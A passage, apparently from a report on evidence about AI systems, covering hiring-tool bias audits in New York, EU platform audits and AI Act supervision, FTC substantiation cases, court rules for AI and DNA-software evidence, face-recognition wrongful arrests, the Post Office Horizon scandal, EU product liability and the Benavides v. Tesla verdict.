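The rules for existing products make the effects of the delay worse. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, that unit and all later units of the same type and model are exempt from the high-risk duties until the design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the technical documentation, although frequent updates may make this rare for software. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

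The argument about standards is also stronger for some duties than for others. A provider needs a standard to know whether 95 percent accuracy is enough, but not to count errors in a sample, sign the test report and keep the file. Lawmakers could have started those duties on time and postponed the rest, which would have given authorities test files to learn from.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

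New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, but it does not need the city's approval.

The main measure is the *impact ratio*:

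impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline they adopted in 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, but might lose a discrimination lawsuit.

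A ratio is also hard to interpret without the sample size. With 100 men and 100 women, the 95 percent interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.51 to 1.10, so the tool might even favour women. With 1,000 of each, it runs from about 0.66 to 0.85, which still includes 0.8.

For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a serious disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, which means they are equal. But if the employer interviews only the top 50 and all of them are men, no woman gets an interview. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees, since a tool that selected people at random would have a ratio close to 1.

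Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. About 5 percent of the employers therefore had an audit available, but the others did not necessarily break the law.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the tool's output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or override conclusions reached in other ways. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer without an audit may use no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. An employer whose auditor finds a ratio of 0.6 also has a reason to reconsider whether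 the law covers its tool.

*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, similarly found from interviews with 16 experts and practitioners that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. One reason was that the law left employers, software vendors and auditors to decide what its key terms meant.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the department's work. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. Some of these may not be violations, because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers, but the difference is still large enough to matter.

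The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected 75 percent of them. Few candidates would have known to call anyway, since they would not know an employer had used a tool if it broke the law by failing to notify them.

### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a stricter form of published audit for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, the company must pay an independent firm to check its compliance with the Act, including its duties to assess and reduce risks from its recommendation systems.

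The rules on independence are more detailed than New York's. In the year before the audit, the firm must not have sold the company other services related to the matters it examines, and it must agree not to sell any in the year after. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result. The company has to provide the relevant data, open its premises and answer questions.

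A 2023 supplement to the Act explains what counts as evidence. Auditors can use documents, databases, interviews and tests, including tests of algorithms. They must reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance accountants use. For each duty, they conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so readers have to check the separate conclusions to see whether a platform failed one duty or many. Auditors who can't reach a conclusion have to explain why.

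The criteria remain a weakness because platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a recommendation system meets that standard. The company gives the auditors the benchmarks it used to judge its own compliance. The auditors can criticise those benchmarks, but the audit still starts from the company's definition of success, much like a check of a developer's own claims.

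The company has to publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission gets the full text.

These audits now matter for the AI Act as well. When an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, the European Union examines it first through the platform's risk assessment and audit, though the Commission's AI Office can still investigate separately. Starting there avoids duplicate work, but an audit with weak criteria could then influence decisions under both laws.

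### Proof after a claim in the United States

US advertising law doesn't generally require a company to test an AI product before selling it. It requires a seller who makes a factual claim to have *substantiation*, meaning a reasonable basis for the claim at the time of making it. The FTC explained the rule in a 1984 policy statement. How much evidence a claim needs depends on:

- the type of claim and product
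- the benefits of a true claim and the harm from a false one
- the cost of producing the evidence
- what experts in the field consider reasonable

If an advertisement mentions a particular level of support, such as "tests prove", the seller must have at least that much.

The timing of a test can decide a case. Suppose a seller advertises 95 percent accuracy in June without evidence and runs its first good test in September. Even if the test supports the figure, the seller broke the rule by advertising without evidence from June to September. The FTC may consider the later test when deciding whether a case is worth bringing.

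The FTC's 2024 case against Evolv Technologies concerned its claims about Express, a scanner that uses sensors and AI to look for weapons at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to the FTC's complaint, Evolv claimed that Express would detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife through a school's scanner undetected and stabbed another student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. If that means half of the people entering triggered false alarms, a school with 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning.

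Raising a detection system's sensitivity increases both its detection rate and its false alarm rate. A seller could truthfully report the detection rate at a high setting and the false alarm rate at a low one, but no customer would get both. A useful test gives the two rates at the same setting.

Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement bars the company from making unsupported claims about what its scanners can detect and how accurate they are, and allowed certain schools to cancel their contracts. The order did not require an independent test of Express, so the case didn't produce a reliable detection rate that other schools could use.

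Substantiation law costs honest sellers little and covers every industry, but it depends on someone making a claim precise enough to test. The agency also usually acts late. Pieces Technologies, for example, had generated millions of hospital summaries by the time Texas settled with it. Injured customers may be able to sue separately under product liability law.

### What regulators can check themselves

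On paper, Europe's market surveillance authorities, the national agencies that police products on sale, have full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, according to the copy of the law published by Hannes Snellman, a Finnish law firm. They can see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if checks of the data and documentation have proved insufficient. They can use their powers remotely, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page.

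The AI Office, instead of national authorities, supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises those built into very large platforms. For example, the AI Office would usually supervise a chatbot sold by the developer of its model, while a hiring tool that another company built on the same model would be supervised by a national authority, which may have far fewer specialists.

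The 2026 amendment lets AI Office officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to provide access to its AI system. They can also order a company to keep data that it would otherwise delete, which could partly solve the problem of logs being kept for only six months, if the order comes in time. The office can appoint outside experts and auditors. If a company refuses an inspection, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover.

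Regulators need staff to use these powers. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers and administrators. The amendment provides for "adequate resources" for the office but gives no number. If an authority repeated the clinic-letter test, with two clinicians each scoring all 400 summaries at ten minutes per summary, the scoring would take about 133 hours of clinicians' time for one version of one product, not counting time spent resolving disagreements.

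Regulators therefore depend heavily on companies' own evidence, and they are often better at finding gaps in it than at measuring performance. In another 2024 case, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which said it had trained its face recognition software on millions of faces, had used images of only about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. An investigator can establish that from company records without running the software. The software's error rate for women or older people is harder to establish, because someone has to collect suitable images of faces and test the software on them.

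An authority can do more with a small staff by checking a provider's tests instead of repeating them. Suppose the provider has saved 400 outputs and passed nearly all of them, but 5 percent of the passes are wrong. If an expert rescores 60 randomly chosen passes, there is about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong pass, which would justify a larger check. At ten minutes per output, the rescoring takes ten hours.

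Rescoring can't reveal that a company chose easy cases or left a bad test out of the file. To detect either, the authority needs cases the company didn't choose. EU product law lets authorities buy samples under a cover identity, so an inspector could open an ordinary customer account and submit new cases through it. The authority would still have to pay experts to score the results.

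## How courts use test evidence

Courts deal with AI systems in two kinds of dispute. In one, a party offers a system's output as evidence of something else, such as a face match to show who cashed a cheque, and the judge decides whether the jury may hear it. In the other, someone claims that the system injured them or that its seller misdescribed it. The court then needs evidence about the system itself, most of which belongs to the company that made it.

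### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence controls expert testimony. The side that calls a qualified expert has to show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the expert applied those methods reliably to the case

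In the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), committee chair Judge Jesse Furman explains that a 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule because many federal courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court listed five factors for judging whether a method is reliable. If the hospital sued the seller of the clinic-letter tool and called the auditor as an expert, the judge would apply these factors to the audit rather than the tool.

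| Factor | Question | The clinic-letter audit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Has anyone tested the method? | Random sampling is well tested, but nobody has tested this scoring guide elsewhere |
| Review | Have other specialists examined it? | An outside statistician reviewed the work, but no journal has published it |
| Error rate | How often is the method wrong? | The interval covers sampling error; nobody measured how often the clinicians miss errors |
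| Standards | Do written rules control its use? | The scoring guide and the decision rule |
| Acceptance | Do specialists generally accept it? | They accept the Wilson interval; the parties wrote their own definition of a serious error |

A judge does not have to find all five factors in the expert's favour, and may consider others. Some states still use an older test based only on whether the expert's method is generally accepted in its field. Even if the judge admits the testimony, the other side can cross-examine the auditor and call its own expert.

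### Software that separates mixed DNA

Courts have argued about these factors for years over software that analyses DNA from several people. A swab from a gun may carry traces of everyone who touched it. The software calculates a *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = chance of this DNA result if the suspect contributed ÷ chance of it if an unknown person contributed instead

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a program called STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million for a man accused of possessing a gun illegally. The trial judge excluded the result, partly because the man's share of the DNA was only about 7 percent. A presidential advisory council had concluded in 2016 that such programs were reliable for mixtures of up to three people when the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent. The appeals court reversed after considering other studies. In one, STRmix compared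 mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people who had not contributed and correctly excluded 99.1 percent of them.

Most of the wrong inclusions had low ratios, so the error rate for a ratio of 49 million should be far below 0.9 percent. If the program is well calibrated, a person who did not contribute will get a ratio that high at most once in 49 million comparisons. But nobody can confirm a rate that small by counting. By the rule of three, doing so would take about 147 million independent comparisons without a ratio that high. Even if none of the 300,000 people had scored that high, the study would support only a rate below one in 100,000. The rest of the claim depends on the program's statistical model and on whether the code implements it correctly.

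In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, the defence asked to read the code of TrueAllele, the DNA-analysis program prosecutors relied on. Cybergenetics, which makes the program, argued that validation studies had already shown that it worked, that the code was a trade secret, and that reading its roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The company offered an inspection on strict terms, including a $1 million penalty if the code leaked. The appeals court instead ordered access under a protective order, so that the defence could examine the code before the trial judge decided whether the results were admissible.

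Cybergenetics was right that a validation study tests what a program does, and that someone reading 170,000 lines of code can easily miss a fault. But a study can also miss faults that appear only in unusual samples. In 2016, a defence expert who read the code of New York City's own DNA program found an undisclosed function that dropped some of the data from the calculation. The finding did not prove any particular result wrong, but it showed that the program did not work quite as its makers had described.

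A program also has to be validated for the laboratory whose data it analyzes. In a New York murder case, also in 2016, TrueAllele's result was inconclusive, while STRmix linked the defendant to the sample. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory that had produced the DNA data had not validated the program for its own work.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a judge can examine an AI system through an expert who relies on it, but a party might offer the system's output with no expert at all. Furman gives the example of face recognition results presented by a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the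 culprit.

The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee revised the draft after two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

| | Published draft, August 2025 | Revised draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
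| Covers | "Machine-generated" evidence that would need an expert if a person gave it | The same, but only for products of artificial intelligence |
| Requirements | Rule 702's four, by cross-reference | The same four, written out |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required; other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not mentioned | Required |
| Exempt | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court may accept without proof |

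The revised draft's explanatory note would have judges ask many of the questions an auditor asks. They would ask whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. They would also ask whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system and whether the other side can get access. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but an expert could still get it admitted with validation studies that show a low error rate.

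Commenters raised different objections, but most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and the revised draft drops it. The replacement is still broad because it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals set by people.

The American Bar Association considers the proposed rule redundant because the existing rules already deal with complex computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The existing rules do so when an expert testifies, but the draft covers cases without one. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the draft because parties could otherwise use AI to avoid the checks that apply to human experts, according to ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

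Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. A few said that there was nothing to fix so far and that the committee should wait to see how AI develops. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

One submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) urged the committee to write standards for machines instead of reusing those for human experts. Furman points out that AI evidence would then be subject to different rules depending on whether an expert testifies.

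Bellin would treat a statement by an AI system as *hearsay*. Witnesses generally may not repeat another person's statement to prove that it is true, but there are many exceptions for statements that courts consider trustworthy. The committee thought the hearsay rule a poor fit because its usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach would at least bar the police officer, by default, from repeating ChatGPT's conclusion. A judge would still need something like the questions in the draft note to decide which outputs to admit.

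In May 2026, the committee decided to study the revised draft further instead of publishing it. It scheduled a session with technical experts and lawyers for 15 October. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the session was to examine whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Until then, lawyers who want to challenge AI output offered without an expert witness have to rely on older and looser rules.

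Rule 901(b)(9) covers *authenticity*, meaning that an item is what a party says it is. A party can meet the rule with evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but the judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item authentic. Another rule accepts a signed certificate that a record came from a particular machine. An authentic record can still be wrong, as can an entry in a tamper-evident log.

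### What a face match proves

Suppose face recognition software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. At a passport gate, the software compares each traveller with one photograph, so it would let through one in 100,000 people carrying someone else's passport. Police searching for a suspect may compare one image with a million photographs:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false matches

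Suppose the software is right in 99.999 percent of comparisons with the wrong person. If the culprit is in the database and the software finds them, there will be about 11 matches, each with roughly a one in 11 chance of being right. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the culprit is in the database, each match's chance of being right falls to about 5 percent.

The same result follows from the general rule for combining evidence:

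odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before the search, the odds that a particular person in the database is the culprit are about one to a million. A match is 100,000 times as likely for the culprit as for anyone else, so it raises the odds to one to ten. A DNA result with a likelihood ratio of 49 million would raise the same starting odds to 49 to one, a probability of 98 percent, if the ratio is correct.

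Further evidence can quickly reduce the number of suspects if it is independent of facial appearance. If a phone's location fits only one innocent person in 1,000, the expected number of false matches falls from ten to 0.01, and a person who matches both the face and the location is very probably the culprit. An eyewitness who picks the same person from a set of photographs adds much less, because the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit.

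Many police systems return the most similar faces in order, however poor the resemblance, so a false match rate measured at a fixed score does not apply to their results. To judge a match, a defendant would need to know how many photographs the police searched, what score the software gave, who else was on the list and whether the image was good enough. In *State v. Miles*, decided on 24 June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously required prosecutors to disclose any use of face recognition in a criminal investigation and how it contributed to the case. EPIC (2026), which had filed a brief supporting disclosure, reports that the court rejected a rigid checklist but said basic information would usually be the "minimum necessary to safeguard a defendant's right to a fair trial".

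Disclosure at trial comes too late for someone already in jail. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to the complaint, the department's policy treated face matches only as leads.

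On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith let the case continue. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, quotes the judge as writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also found good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The judge refused at this stage to grant Kilmer *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law.

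Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling does not establish that he relied only on the match, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The federal evidence rules do not apply to warrant applications either, so Rule 707 would not have helped Osorio. It could have helped if the warrant application had described the match as a lead and identified what evidence, if any, supported it.

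CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. This is not an error rate, because nobody has counted all the searches or all the mistaken arrests.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A 1984 law, in force from January 1986, required prosecutors to prove that a computer was working before they could use its records. The Law Commission criticised this requirement as impractical, and Parliament repealed it with effect from April 2000, after which the older presumption in favour of machines applied.

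The Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, at about the same time. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran it, and often prosecuted them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. In 2010, a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults, without success.

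Under the presumption, a defendant needs evidence that only the other side has. A subpostmaster could see that the accounts did not balance, but not why. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors with thousands of entries, which became central evidence when about 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019, the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The judge compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament cleared hundreds more in 2024.

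An accounting system such as Horizon can be right nearly all the time and still produce false shortfalls. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month and a bug creates a false shortfall once in 10,000 balances. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year, or more than 200 over 15 years. Investigators see only the branches with a shortfall, so they need to know what share of shortfalls bugs caused, which the system's 99.99 percent success rate across all balances does not measure.

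The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption between January and April 2025, and the presumption was still in force at the end of that year. Restoring the 1984 rule would have its own problems, because it let people certify computers they knew little about. In 2021, a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed disclosure in stages. The party relying on a computer would first hand over its error logs, records of changes and audit reports. It would have to prove that the system was reliable only if these raised doubts. Two members of the group, Bev Littlewood and Peter Ladkin, have written on the limits of safety arguments.

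This proposal is better than a certificate because it puts the burden on the side that has the records. It still depends on that side's honesty, since a prosecutor who withholds the error log can also withhold the audit that mentions it. The ministry also has to decide which computers to cover, a version of the American dispute over "machine-generated" evidence. The ministry suggested leaving out everyday items such as text messages and photographs.

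### The standard of proof in a civil case

When a dispute is about the system itself, a court applies a different standard to test results than an auditor does. The auditor called the clinic-letter claim "undecidable" because the interval around 388 passes out of 400 included the promised 95 percent. In an ordinary contract case, a judge asks only which side is more likely to be right. A hospital claiming that the tool fell short of the promise would have to prove it. The hospital would lose, because someone who began with no view about the tool's true pass rate would, after seeing these results, put the chance that it is below 95 percent at about 4 percent.

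Suppose only 376 summaries, or 94 percent, had passed. The interval would run from 91.2 to 95.9 percent, so the auditor would still call the claim undecidable. But the chance that the true rate is below 95 percent would be about 85 percent, which could be enough for the hospital to win. The parties can avoid this conflict by agreeing in the contract that the auditor's rule decides the matter. Courts also weigh evidence that can't be included in this calculation, such as emails in which the seller's staff discuss a known fault.

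An injured person has a harder task, because an error rate does not show what happened in one case. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but a software fault could still have caused a particular crash. A single bad crash also does not prove the design is defective. A claimant usually needs records of the event and an explanation of how the system caused it.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

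Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A person claiming compensation must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

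Suppose an AI system's summary of a clinic letter gives ten times the right dose, the GP prescribes it and the patient is injured. If the patient sues and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the system's seller to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The letter, the summary and the medical record would probably be enough. Any disclosure order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

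The directive then lets the patient rely on presumptions, each of which the seller can rebut.

| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The seller failed to disclose the evidence | The tool was defective | The seller withholds its log of known errors |
| The tool broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The tool was defective | The tool lacks logging that the law requires |
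| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The tool was defective | The summary lists another patient's medicines |
| The tool was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm | An overdose follows a wrong dose in a summary |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the model changed the dose |

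The last of these matters most for AI. The directive's introduction gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and national courts will have to decide what counts as "excessively difficult".

The first presumption is stronger than anything ISA 705 offers an auditor, who cannot give an adverse opinion just because a company refuses access. But a seller only has to disclose what it has. The AI Act will generally let providers delete their logs after six months, while an injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is responsible. If the logs are gone, the patient may have to rely on one of the other presumptions. The presumption for broken safety rules cannot yet be based on the AI Act's high-risk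 duties, because lawmakers have postponed them.

A good test result may not protect the seller either. A result showing that 97 percent of summaries have no serious error also shows that about 3 percent do, and the court may decide that patients are entitled to expect better.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. A hospital that paid for a useless tool has to rely on its contract, and a job applicant rejected by a biased system has to use discrimination law. The Commission proposed a companion law to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

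### The recovered data in Benavides v. Tesla

American courts have no equivalent list of presumptions, so plaintiffs depend on *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S was travelling through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when the driver bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

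The car had sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find the file. Their experts recovered data from a chip in the car's computer, including traces of the upload, and Tesla then located the file on its servers. Its lawyer told the jury the company had been "clumsy" but had not hidden anything.

The recovered data let the experts reconstruct what the car's software had detected and whether it had warned the driver. The data also helped Tesla argue that the driver had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding the car's automatic speed control. But the data could not show how often Autopilot failed in similar places, so the plaintiffs also relied on evidence about its design, the roads where Tesla allowed drivers to use it, and how the company had described it to buyers.

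In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and the driver 67 percent. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The plaintiffs' position would have been weaker if the file had really been lost. Under the federal rules, a judge may tell jurors to assume that lost electronic data were unfavourable to a company only if the company intended to keep the data from the other side. Intent is hard to prove, particularly when software deletes the data automatically. A lawyer who asks a company soon after an accident to preserve its records therefore has a much better chance of getting them than one who waits until the lawsuit begins.
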